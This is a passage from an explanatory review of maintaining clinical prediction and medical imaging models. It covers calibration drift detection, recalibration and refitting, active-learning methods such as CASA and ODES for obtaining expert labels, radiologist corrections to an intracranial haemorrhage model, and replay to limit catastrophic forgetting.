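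Drift can be much larger. Van Calster and colleagues cite data on 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, gave an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The average prediction had gone from about a third above the actual death rate to almost three times that rate.

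Davis, Matheny and colleagues built a detector for this kind of drift. As Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes it, the system compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes become available. It keeps a calibration curve, which gives the observed frequency of an event at each level of predicted risk. The system adjusts the curve slightly after each new outcome, so recent patients gradually come to influence it more than older ones. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% have lately had the event 7% of the time, the calibration error at that level is three percentage points.

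The system stores these errors for a window of recent patients and repeatedly divides the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error is higher in the newer part than in the older one, by more than chance would explain, the system raises an alarm and drops the older patients from the window. The remaining patients are candidates for updating the model. In simulations, most of them had arrived after the drift began. This matters because an update based on a mixture of old and new conditions would correct only part of the error.

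This detector measures the harm directly, but it needs outcomes from many patients. If a hospital has 1,000 admissions a month and about 6% involve kidney injury, the monthly kidney injury rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. That is as large as the entire fall over the nine years in the Veterans Affairs data, so the hospital would have to combine many months of data to detect gradual drift. The detector was accurate in simulations and case studies, but these do not show how its alarms would affect care.

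### Recalibrating or refitting the model

A drift alarm does not mean that the model needs retraining. Recalibration leaves the original model intact and corrects its predicted risks with a formula:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The logit of a risk p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Developers estimate the intercept a and the slope b from recent patients whose outcomes they know. With a = 0 and b = 1, the predictions stay the same. The intercept moves all risks up or down, while the slope changes how widely they spread. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 indicates that the old predictions were too extreme. Such a model might predict a risk of nearly 100% for a group of patients in which only 75% have the event.

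For EuroSCORE at the end of the study period, a slope of 1 and an intercept of roughly −1.05 would lower the average prediction from 7.6% to about 2.8%. A patient's predicted risk of 20% would fall to 8%, and another's of 5% would fall to 1.8%, so the first patient would still have the higher risk. Any positive slope preserves the order of every pair of patients, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive factor and adding the same amount to both cannot reverse their order. The AUC therefore stays the same, as does the order of patients on a clinician's list. A negative slope would reverse that order and suggest a serious fault in the model or the data.

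Recalibration can still change which patients trigger alerts. If the alert threshold is a 10% risk, the first patient would trigger an alert before the correction but not after it. This is an improvement if doctors chose 10% because treatment is worthwhile above that risk. If the hospital chose it to limit the number of alerts, staff can apply the same formula to the threshold, lowering it to 3.7%, so that the same patients trigger alerts as before. However, separate corrections for two hospitals or scanners can change how patients rank across them, even though the order within each stays the same.

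Refitting estimates the weight of every predictor again. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* gives the results of three ways of updating a model of heart and lung complications after lung surgery, using data from Chinese patients. The table shows some of the weights:

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
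| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Sex | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | 0.906 |
| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The new slope multiplied every weight by about 1.34, so the predictors kept their relative importance. Refitting changed each one separately. In the original model, open chest surgery multiplied a patient's odds of complications by 1.6, but in the refitted model it multiplied them by 0.4. Two patients who differed only in the type of surgery would therefore change places. The AUC rose by only 0.009, well within its margin of error of about 0.06. (The difference of 0.001 after recalibration presumably comes from rounding, since the order of patients was the same.)

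A fertility model behaved similarly. In *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, the intercept alone needed almost no correction, but recalibration gave a slope of about 0.75, which means the original predictions were too extreme. Refitting the model reversed the direction of some predictors' effects, including that of male infertility.

Studies that follow models over time mostly favour the smaller intervention. In a later study, Davis and colleagues predicted kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. They compared an unchanged model, a model retrained every year and a model updated only when monitoring called for it. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that, over six years, the unchanged model overpredicted risk, while the monitored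 one was better calibrated. The monitored model was retrained once and recalibrated twice, which suggests that retraining was sometimes necessary, but not every year.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) tested several strategies on a model that predicts deaths. Frequent recalibration performed best, and its results depended least on how often the researchers updated the model or how far back their data went. The 2023 simulation helps explain such results. When the event rate changed, the model that was never updated ranked patients as well as the updated ones, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of the ideal value of 1. Only its intercept drifted steadily, so a new intercept would have corrected most of the error.

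Recalibration also has the advantage of estimating only one or two numbers, while refitting may estimate dozens from the same patients. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found a new intercept more reliable than full refitting when they had few current outcomes and the error affected all risk levels alike. Routine updates could make predictions more variable, and a newer model was not automatically better.

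Even when conditions change quickly, the need for enough data limits how closely a model can follow them. Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, updated a model for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 as their treatment and prospects changed. A short window of recent patients follows such changes closely but may contain too few cases, while a long one mixes different stages of the pandemic. As a compromise, Levy and colleagues used the latest 2,000 patients.

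Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed a test that compares the available ways to update a model, so that the method is not chosen by habit. The test, presented in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, limits overfitting and allows for the uncertainty of small samples. According to Davis in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, it is meant to recommend a simple update unless a more complex one would perform better.

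Sometimes it is best not to adapt a model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium across several hospitals for years and found no significant change in their AUCs. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis of the benefits and harms of acting on the predictions found no effect on the models' clinical usefulness. Recalibration is not enough, however, when a model no longer separates ill patients from healthy ones, because it cannot change how the model ranks them.

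### Investigating an alarm

Developers should first rule out a fault in the data. Suppose a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1 becomes 88, and a model that expects the old unit will wrongly indicate kidney failure in patients across the hospital. If developers retrain the working model on these values, it may adapt to the wrong unit and then fail again when someone corrects it.

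*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) suggests several initial checks for an investigator. Simple rules can find blanks and missing-value codes such as −9, which a model could mistake for a measurement. Experts can write further rules to catch impossible combinations, and new or obsolete diagnosis codes may explain why a condition seems to have vanished. Some values are missing for clinical reasons rather than through error. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some emergency patients may have lacked laboratory results because doctors moved them to intensive care so quickly. Filling those gaps with typical values would make very ill patients look average.

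If the investigator finds a broken feed, the hospital should repair it and run the affected cases through the unchanged model again. If the predictions return to normal, the feed was the cause and the model does not need an update. Staff also need to identify any patients whose care relied on the wrong predictions. If the repair will take time, the hospital can switch the model off for the affected patients.

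If the data are correct, the next step is to find where and when the change began. A breakdown by site, machine and patient group can narrow the search, as separate figures for each X-ray unit did in Grampian. People still have to judge the cause of a shift, because Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automatic method for identifying it. Badea and colleagues suggest basing the response on the type of alarm. A change in the model's internal representation calls for a check of image acquisition and processing, even if the outputs are stable. An alarm linked to harm may justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

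The investigator then needs recent cases that represent the hospital's current patients and have confirmed outcomes, to check calibration and AUC separately, both overall and for the groups most likely to have changed. A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter to patients, particularly in a large health system, where even tiny differences reach significance. If the model still ranks patients well, a new threshold or recalibration may be enough. Otherwise, the developers will have to retrain it, which takes many more labelled cases. In imaging, an expert often has to label each one.

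## How experts supply the labels for an update

Labelling images to retrain a model can take a lot of an expert's time. Outlining a heart, for example, means tracing several structures on one slice after another. Scanners produce images much faster than experts can label them, so developers have to choose which images experts should label. Active learning means choosing them so that the model learns as much as possible from a limited number of labels.

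The simplest kind of active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled images, and developers can take their time choosing the most useful ones for experts to label. In a working hospital, however, images arrive one after another, and developers don't know what future images will look like. If they use up the experts' time on images from the current scanner, they may have none left for images from the next one.

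### Choosing images from a stream

*Continual Active Learning Using Pseudo-Domains for Limited Labelling Resources* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) presents CASA, an early method for choosing which images an expert should label. Developers first train a model on fully labelled images from one scanner, and CASA then selects from the unlabelled images that arrive afterwards. It doesn't use the scanner details stored with each image, because hospitals record these inconsistently.

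Instead, CASA groups images by style, such as their contrast and texture. It passes each image through a separate network that learned from other images and never changes. Each layer of this network produces a set of feature maps, which record where certain visual patterns occur. For every pair of maps, CASA calculates how strongly the two patterns occur together:

G(i, j) = (fᵢ · fⱼ) ÷ (N × M)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are two feature maps, each written as a list of M numbers, and N is the number of maps in the layer. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. This total covers the whole image, so it reflects which patterns occur together but not where. Two scans from the same machine can therefore have similar values even if the hearts differ in shape. CASA compresses the values to 30 numbers, which locate the image in a space of styles.

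A cluster of images in this space is a pseudo-domain. It has a centre and a radius, which is twice the average distance of its members from the centre. A new image joins the pseudo-domain with the nearest centre if it falls within the radius. Otherwise, it is stored unlabelled in an outlier memory. Once the memory holds 10 images, CASA searches it for a group in which every image is close to every other. Such a group becomes a new pseudo-domain, and CASA sends all its images to the expert for labelling, as far as the budget allows. CASA discards any image that stays in the memory too long without joining a group, so one scan with an odd artefact does not use up any labels.

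CASA stops requesting labels for a pseudo-domain once the model's average score on the most recently labelled images in it passes a fixed threshold, which was a Dice score of 0.75 for heart outlines. Each score compares the expert's label with the answer the model gave before training on that image. The labelled images go into a small training memory with equal space for each pseudo-domain, and the model keeps training on a mixture of old and new styles, which is a form of replay.

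Perkonigg and colleagues tested CASA on three tasks, with images from four sources arriving one after another. No radiologist took part, because the datasets already had annotations. In the heart task, the stream contained 4,298 slices and the budget allowed labels for a tenth of them, or about 430. The researchers compared CASA with two simpler rules that had the same budget. One labelled every tenth image, and the other labelled images on which the model was uncertain. The table gives the average Dice scores over five runs:

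| | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.814 | 0.690 | 0.718 | 0.340 |
| Every tenth image | 0.819 | 0.707 | 0.761 | 0.564 |
| Uncertain images | 0.816 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.652 |
| CASA | 0.812 | 0.731 | 0.803 | 0.676 |
| All images labelled | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The model first learned from Siemens images, and none of the three rules changed its score on them by more than 0.005. With a tenth of the labels, CASA achieved about 60% of full labelling's improvement on GE images and 85% on Philips images. Its average for Canon is less dependable because the runs differed widely. In one, CASA used up its labelling budget before the first Canon image arrived.

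The stopping rule may have contributed to this. Even a model trained only on GE images, all of them labelled, scored just 0.718 on that scanner, below the 0.75 threshold at which CASA stopped requesting labels. CASA's pseudo-domains mixed GE and Philips images, so the threshold may still have been reachable. But if a scanner's images are too hard for the model to reach the threshold, CASA will keep requesting labels for them until the budget runs out.

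The size of the budget also affected which rule worked best. When the budget covered a fifth or an eighth of the heart images, CASA did clearly better than the simpler rules on the Canon images. When it covered only a twentieth, CASA used up its labels before the Canon images arrived, and the best rule was to label every twentieth image, which spread the labels evenly. Perkonigg and colleagues suggest adding to the budget as more images arrive. They varied the budget only in the heart task.

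In the second task, finding lung nodules on CT, CASA was more accurate than both simpler rules on all four sources. The last source remained difficult. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed nodules and false alarms, rose from 0.159 to 0.229, compared with 0.454 when all images had labels. Its nodules were also smaller, averaging 6.0 mm in diameter rather than 8.3 mm.

CASA had its clearest advantage in the third task, estimating a person's age from a brain MRI. On the last scanner, it reduced the average error from 15.9 years to 6.5, while the simpler rules still had errors of 12.9 and 15.5 years. Labelling at regular intervals also caused forgetting. The error on the original scanner rose from 6.4 to 11.9 years, whereas it stayed at 6.4 with CASA. Labelling was supposed to stop once the average error fell below 5 years, but the final model did not reach that level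 on any scanner, so labelling probably ended when the budget ran out.

CASA's advantage depended on scanners arriving in sequence. When the researchers shuffled the heart images so that all four scanner makes appeared throughout, labelling every tenth image produced higher Dice scores than CASA on every make, including 0.745 against 0.652 on Canon images. Most hospitals use several scanners at once and occasionally buy a new one, so their images fall between these two cases. If the mix of machines is stable, labelling images at regular intervals may be enough.

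### Labelling small patches between patients

CASA has the expert label whole images and stores some of them for later training. *ODES* (Islam, Nag and colleagues, 2025) stores no images and uses labels on only 1% of the area of selected slices. After a patient's MRI scan, the model outlines the organs, an expert labels a few small patches, and the model updates before the next patient. The researchers expect the expert to label the patches during the turnover time between one patient's scan and the next.

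ODES first selects the slices that differ most from the model's original training images. It does this with the model's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These layers store the mean and standard deviation that each signal had during the original training. ODES calculates the same two numbers for a new slice and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell-shaped distributions is:

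divergence = ln(σ₁ ÷ σ₀) + (σ₀² + (μ₀ − μ₁)²) ÷ (2σ₁²) − ½

The mean and standard deviation are μ₀ and σ₀ for the original images and μ₁ and σ₁ for the new slice. If both match, the divergence is zero. If the mean has shifted by one standard deviation and the spread is unchanged, the divergence is 0.5. ODES adds up the divergences of all the signals and keeps the slices with the highest totals. This step needs no labels. The researchers tried keeping 10%, 50% and 100% of the slices.

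Next, ODES looks for the most useful patches within each slice. It measures the model's uncertainty about each pixel by its entropy:

uncertainty = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the model's estimated probability that the pixel belongs to class c, such as liver or background. A pixel with a probability of 50% for each of two classes has an uncertainty of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an uncertainty of about 0.06. ODES averages the pixels' uncertainty over a square patch. It then calculates the patch's impurity with the same formula, replacing p(c) with the share of the patch's pixels that the model has assigned to class c. A patch entirely inside the predicted liver has an impurity of zero, and one that is half liver and half background has an impurity of 0.69.

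ODES multiplies uncertainty by impurity, so it gives the highest scores to patches on predicted boundaries where the model is unsure. But if the model mistakes an entire kidney for background, the impurity there is zero, and so is the patch's score. ODES would not show the expert that area, even though a label there might be especially useful.

The highest-scoring patches may also lie side by side on the same stretch of boundary, where a second label adds little information. To spread them out, ODES starts with the highest-scoring location and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen. It does this once using distances in the image and once using differences in the model's internal description of each location, because two distant patches can look much alike. Locations near the chosen points receive a higher diversity weight. The final score is uncertainty × impurity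 × diversity weight, and the expert labels the top patches until they cover 1% of the slice.

In the main test, a model trained on one type of abdominal MRI received another, in which the signals from fat and water combine differently. The researchers compared ODES with six methods that adapt to new images without any labels. Such methods may adjust the normalisation layers to suit the new images, for instance, or train the model on its own outlines. The table shows the Dice scores:

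| | Liver | Left kidney | Right kidney | Spleen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.878 | 0.380 | 0.189 | 0.673 | 0.530 |
| Best label-free method | 0.879 | 0.649 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.732 |
| ODES, 10% of slices | 0.884 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| ODES, all slices | 0.889 | 0.724 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement did not require an expert. The best label-free method raised the mean by 0.202, and ODES added a further 0.036 to 0.054. But adapting without labels carried a small risk. On the liver, which the original model already outlined well, five of the six label-free methods scored slightly lower than no adaptation.

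Expert labels helped more when the new images differed more. On a second dataset, whose scans had four types of contrast, the score for outlining the liver was 0.263 without adaptation and 0.584 with the best label-free method. ODES scored 0.661 when experts labeled a tenth of the slices and 0.717 when they labeled all of them. The gap was smaller in a third test, on the prostate, where the best label-free method scored 0.749 and ODES scored 0.775 to 0.793.

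A reviewer for MICCAI, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that a method with expert labels could be expected to beat methods without them. Comparing versions of ODES with one another is a better way to judge its selection process. With a tenth of the slices chosen at random and no diversity weighting, the mean Dice score in the four-organ test was 0.743. Choosing slices by divergence alone raised it to 0.759, diversity weighting alone raised it to 0.754, and the two together raised it to 0.768. All four versions chose uncertain patches on boundaries, so the comparison does not show how well randomly placed patches would have worked.

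ODES also loses performance by discarding each scan after a single update. Two earlier active-learning methods, RIPU and LabOR, store the images and labels and train on them repeatedly. With the same 1% budget and a separate set of test scans, they scored 0.887 and 0.869, against 0.842 for ODES. The same reviewer doubted that a hospital would need to discard its scans so soon. Islam and colleagues replied that the method suits mobile clinics with little storage and poor access to the cloud. A hospital that can keep its images would probably do better with repeated training.

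Islam and colleagues also claim that ODES avoids catastrophic forgetting, but their test does not establish this. They ran the model through the same 20 batches of new images three times. On the first batch, for example, the Dice score rose from 0.677 to 0.775 and then to 0.806. This shows that the model kept improving on the new type of scan, including scans it had already trained on. To measure forgetting, they would have had to test the adapted model on the original type of scan.

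Another reviewer pointed out that ODES also assumes an expert can annotate scans instantly. If the expert is busy, the next patient must wait or have their scan read by a model that has not yet learned from the previous patient's scan. Like any continuously learning model, it has no numbered version that anyone can test before the next scan.

### Corrections from everyday work

Radiologists already judge scans as part of their work, so a hospital can also collect labels when they notice that a model is wrong. Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025) tried this in Oslo from June to August 2024 and reported it in *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*. VIOLA-AI detects and outlines bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The hospital's researchers had built both the model and NeoMedSys, a platform that connects models to the hospital's image archive.

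Staff sent head scans from the archive to NeoMedSys, and VIOLA-AI returned a result after three minutes on average. The result showed either an outline of the suspected bleed with its volume or a green circle if the model had found none. It was marked as not approved for clinical use. Radiologists looked for missed bleeds, false alarms and poor outlines, and could redraw an outline on the platform. Their own signed reports were ready 35 minutes after the scan, on average.

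Over the three months, 2,167 patients had scans on six CT machines, and radiology reports confirmed 154 bleeds. Liu and colleagues had staff send the scans to the platform manually, to keep the wrong patients and the wrong series of images out of the study. Some staff did not know they were supposed to do this, so many scans arrived later and feedback on those cases could not be immediate.

The researchers compared three versions of the model. Version 1 was trained mainly on 100 cases from a public dataset. Version 2 added 152 cases from another public dataset and 206 from local hospitals, all collected outside NeoMedSys. Version 3 added 40 bleed cases that radiologists had corrected on the platform. The table shows each version's performance on the 154 bleeds and on 150 scans without a bleed. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the model detected, and specificity is the share of scans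 without a bleed that it correctly cleared.

| | Training cases added | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100 | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.873 |
| Version 2 | 358 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.913 |
| Version 3 | 40 | 0.903 | 0.893 | 0.949 |

Only the last step between version 1 and version 3 used radiologists' corrections from the platform, although Liu and colleagues credit radiologists' feedback with the whole improvement. The earlier gain came with much more training data from elsewhere, which the model probably needed. *Radiological features of brain hemorrhage through automated segmentation from computed tomography* (2023), an earlier study of VIOLA-AI, notes that the first public dataset did not represent all types of bleeding equally and recommends retraining with more bleeds near the surface of the brain.

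Version 3 detected 139 of 154 bleeds, up from 128 for version 2, with one fewer false alarm. Eleven more detections would be a remarkable gain from only 40 corrections by radiologists, but the test may have included some of the training cases. The 40 corrected cases came from the evaluation on NeoMedSys, and the number of test cases, 154, equals the total number of bleeds confirmed in the study period. Liu and colleagues do not state that they kept the two groups apart. If the groups overlap, some or all of the 11 new detections could be scans on which version 3 had trained.

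For a second test, Liu and colleagues reserved 70 other bleeds and combined them with the same 150 scans without a bleed. Specificity is calculated only from scans without a bleed, so each version should have the same specificity in both tests unless the threshold changed. But version 2 has a specificity of 0.940 in one test and 0.887 in the other, and version 1 has 0.847 and 0.807. Without an explanation for these differences, the second test cannot confirm the benefit of the corrections.

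The scans without a bleed also make the specificities hard to interpret. The researchers chose them because earlier models had tended to raise false alarms on them, often over calcium deposits or blurring from movement. This puts earlier versions at a disadvantage. It also means the false alarm rate among the roughly 2,000 patients without a bleed, which matters more to a radiologist with a full list of scans, was probably lower than the test suggests.

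Catching some of the missed bleeds may not have required retraining. In the examples that Liu and colleagues show, the model had marked the right area but given it a probability of only 0.2 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught these bleeds but also caused more false alarms. The AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.949, so the ranking of the test cases did improve, though any overlap with the training cases would affect this figure too.

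Local labels do not always improve a model. *External Validation and Retraining of DeepBleed* (2023) describes retraining DeepBleed, another model that outlines bleeding in the brain, on scans from 100 local patients. The original and retrained models had similar overall Dice scores on 920 other patients. The original model's median score was already 0.84, which may have left less room for improvement.

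### Labels from a few clicks

Redrawing an outline by hand takes time, and a radiologist on a busy shift may accept a poor one instead. *You Point, I Learn* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work to a few clicks. The user clicks on a structure, and the model outlines it. Where the outline is wrong, the user clicks to mark that spot as inside or outside the structure, and the model redraws the outline. The outline the user accepts becomes the training label.

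The method trains the model to draw the final outline from the first click alone, because the model already gets the outline right with all the clicks and would learn nothing from training with the same clicks. It then adds artificial clicks where the new attempt is still wrong and trains the model to respond to them. Errors near a click count more than those farther away, which teaches the model to correct the whole area around a click. The method also makes a smaller update after each of the user's clicks, so an early correction can improve the rest of the same outline.

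Xu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of retinal photographs and four sets of brain MRI scans. It consistently outperformed earlier methods that learn from clicks, improving the Dice score on brain MRI by more than 10%. But the clicks came from a program that placed them where the outline was wrong. A tired clinician may click in the wrong place or accept an outline with a visible fault, and the model would learn from the mistake. The researchers suggest training only on outlines that the user has confirmed as satisfactory. They did not try to preserve performance on earlier data, which they consider unnecessary for a model that only has to work on the images it currently receives.

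### When experts disagree

Two experts may label the same scan differently even if both are careful. Suppose one radiologist outlines a round tumour 20 pixels across, and another draws the boundary one pixel farther out all round. The Dice score between their outlines is 0.90. For an organ 100 pixels across, the same difference gives a score of 0.98. A model can therefore lose several Dice points on a small structure because it was trained on one expert's labels and tested on another's.

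Active learning may make this problem worse. ODES selects patches on boundaries where the model is uncertain, and experts are likely to find some of these boundaries unclear too. Their labels for these patches may then be less consistent than for randomly chosen ones. With CASA, disagreement could also prolong labelling, because the model's average score against the experts' labels may never reach the stopping threshold if they draw the same structure differently.

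Experts can even disagree about whether a bleed is present. In *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2022), radiologists read the same head scans twice, first alone and later with the help of an AI model. Their average accuracy rose from about 88% alone to 94% with the model, and their agreement with one another rose by 5.71%. However, more agreement does not always mean better labels, because a model can also lead several experts to the same mistake.

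Using signed radiology reports as labels saves experts' time, but the reports contain errors. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) gives examples of bleeds that AI products found but radiologists had left out of their reports. If this happened in the Oslo test, which used reports to decide which patients had a bleed, a correct detection would have counted as a false alarm. Training on such a label would teach the model to ignore a real bleed.

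A second opinion can catch some of these errors, but if two radiologists label every case, they cover half as many cases in the same total time, and a third may have to settle their disagreements. Zhu (2026) proposes a more selective approach in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*. When several outlines are plausible, a system should record the disagreement, ask the clinician a more specific question or refer the case for adjudication. It should apply a correction to later cases only if other readers would make the same one. The paper does not test whether this produces better models.

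### What a labelling budget costs in time

The CASA, ODES and VIOLA-AI studies count labelled images, areas or cases, but none reports how long an expert took to label them. If outlining the three structures in each heart slice took two minutes, CASA's budget of 430 slices would take about 14 hours to label, compared with 143 hours for the whole stream. Perkonigg and colleagues suggest saving more time by letting the model draw a first outline for the expert to correct.

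In ODES, labelling 1% of a 256 by 256 pixel slice means labelling about 655 pixels, the area of a square 26 pixels wide. This can take more than 1% of the time needed to label the whole slice, because even for one patch the expert has to open the slice, recognise the surrounding anatomy and decide where an unclear boundary runs. ODES also picks the hard stretches, whereas a full outline includes many easy ones.

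The number of slices may therefore affect the expert's time more than the area labelled in each. Suppose a scan has 30 slices, and the expert needs 20 seconds to get oriented in each one and 10 seconds to label its patches. Labelling every slice would take 15 minutes, which could be longer than the gap between patients. Labelling a tenth of them would take a minute and a half. In the four-organ test, this reduction lowered the mean Dice score by only 0.018, but the score fell by 0.055 for liver outlines in the second dataset, where the model needed the most help.

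Islam and colleagues told the reviewers that accuracy rises steeply as the labelled area grows from 0.1% to 0.7% of a slice and levels off at around 1%. They gave no figures for this, and the best amount to label may differ for other organs and models. An expert may also be unavailable when the scanner room is free, because the staff preparing the next patient may not be qualified to label the images, and the qualified radiologist may be reading scans from several machines at once.

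Corrections from everyday work take time that is easy to overlook, because somebody has to find the errors first. If a radiologist in Oslo had spent 10 seconds checking the model's output for each of the 2,167 patients, the checking would have taken six hours. Correcting 40 outlines at five minutes each would have taken a little over three hours. Checking only the cases in which the model and the radiology report disagree about whether there is a bleed would be quicker, but it would miss poor outlines of bleeds that both had found.

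Zhu argues that a clinician's attention is the scarcest resource in such a system and that the system should not ask for it by default. A model can still get an unusual image right. ODES requests the same share of labels from every patient, even when the model already outlines that patient's organs well. CASA can stop asking about a style once the model performs well on it, but only after an expert has labelled enough images to show this. Zhu also proposes that the system ask only when an answer could correct the error, and pass the case to a clinician when no small correction would be enough.

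## Updating the model without losing what it knew

Once experts have labelled recent cases, developers can train the model on them, but training on those cases alone can cause catastrophic forgetting. Several kinds of method reduce this forgetting, and they differ in what developers must store and how much they restrict new learning.

### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

Training changes a model in small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error on the current cases, and moves every parameter in the direction that reduces this error. The calculation does not include old cases, so a step can easily make the model worse on them.

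A model with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the problem. It calculates its answer from two features of an image, x and y:

answer = a × x + b × y

Suppose a model computes ax + by from two features, x and y. On the old scanner, x is 1, y is 0 and the correct output is 1, so the original training set a to 1 and left b at 0. On the new scanner, both features are 1 and the correct output is 3, but the model outputs 1. Changing either parameter has the same effect on this error, so gradient training on the new scanner raises both by the same amount and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. This corrects the output on the new scanner but changes the output on the old one from 1 to 2, which is wrong.

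With a = 1 and b = 2, the model would have been right on both scanners. Training missed this solution because other settings fit the new cases equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that a large network has so many parameters that a good solution for new data probably exists close to the old one. But if two scanners produced identical features that required different answers, no setting of a and b could be right for both.

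### Replay of stored cases

Replay mixes stored earlier cases into the training on new ones, so that the developer minimises:

total error = error on new cases + error on stored cases

In the two-parameter model, one stored case from the old scanner is enough. Any value of a other than 1 now causes an error on that case, and training settles at a = 1 and b = 2. A real model needs many more stored cases, and the developer has to decide which ones to keep.

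The team behind CASA tested a rule for this on heart MRI. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, used the same sequence of scanners as in the CASA experiment, but with labels for all 4,298 slices in the stream. Their memory held 128 slices, or about 3% of the stream. Once it was full, each new slice replaced the stored slice closest to it in style. For each layer of a fixed network, the distance in style between two images was:

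distance = Σ (G(i, j) for the new image − G(i, j) for the stored image)² ÷ N²

As in CASA, G(i, j) measures how strongly two visual patterns occur together, and N is the number of patterns in the layer. The method adds up the distances across several layers. A long run of Philips images therefore mostly replaces other Philips images and leaves Siemens images in place. Each training step combined new slices on which the model did poorly with random slices from the memory.

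The table shows average Dice scores after the whole stream. The starting model was much better on Canon images than the one in the CASA experiment, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| New images only | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Memory with random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
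| Dynamic memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| All images together | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

Training only on new images raised the score on Canon, the newest scanner, from 0.763 to 0.848, but cut the score on GE from 0.763 to 0.726. Dynamic memory kept the GE score at 0.762, and its Canon score was only 0.008 lower than with training on new images alone. It also did better on GE than a same-sized memory with random replacement, which suggests that the style rule helped. However, the stream contained 720 labelled GE slices, and the model finished with almost exactly the GE score it had before they arrived, so it avoided forgetting but learned nothing useful about that scanner.

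Training on all the images together gave the highest score on every scanner. A model could therefore perform well on Canon without losing performance on GE, and part of the trade-off came from not keeping or reusing old data. Dynamic memory did not match joint training even with 1,024 stored slices, so memory size explains only part of the gap between them. The jointly trained model also had more training steps.

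### Why developers cannot always keep old data

Joint training works well, but it requires keeping every image and retraining on all of them, which may not be possible. Kumari and colleagues note that privacy regulations may allow access to earlier data for only a short period or not at all. The company that updates a model may also never have had the right to move images from one hospital to another. Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020), in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, doubt that the original training data will always be accessible when a model already in clinical use needs an update.

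The storage needed depends on the type of image. If each heart slice has 256 by 256 pixels and takes two bytes per pixel, the whole stream of 4,298 slices needs about 560 megabytes, which fits on a laptop. A single digitised pathology slide can take more than that. A small replay memory solves the storage problem but not the privacy problem, because it still contains patients' images. Some methods instead replay the network's internal description of old images, or synthetic images from a generator. Either may reveal something about the original patients, so a hospital cannot assume either is anonymous.

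### A change that the memory missed

A replay memory protects only the kinds of variation that its selection rule measures. Perkonigg and colleagues also tested dynamic memory on lung nodules in CT scans. The last dataset in the stream had a different image style and smaller nodules, but the style measure does not capture lesion size. Dynamic memory had an average precision of 0.330 on that dataset, compared with 0.369 for training on new images alone and 0.394 for random replacement.

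Random replacement probably did better because more than half of the stream came from the last dataset, whose images gradually filled the memory. Dynamic memory kept more of the older images, as intended, but this left less room for the small nodules. A developer could add lesion size to the replacement rule, but the rule would still not account for other clinical changes that nobody had thought to measure.

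In this task, a version of dynamic memory that balanced its contents across clusters of similar style beat joint training on the first two datasets, scoring 0.750 and 0.565 against 0.716 and 0.522, but did worse on the other two. Joint training's results varied considerably between runs, and the stream contained only 883 images, so the heart results are stronger evidence.

### Penalties on changing important parameters

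A developer who has to delete the old cases can first record which parameters mattered for them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, then penalises changes to those parameters:

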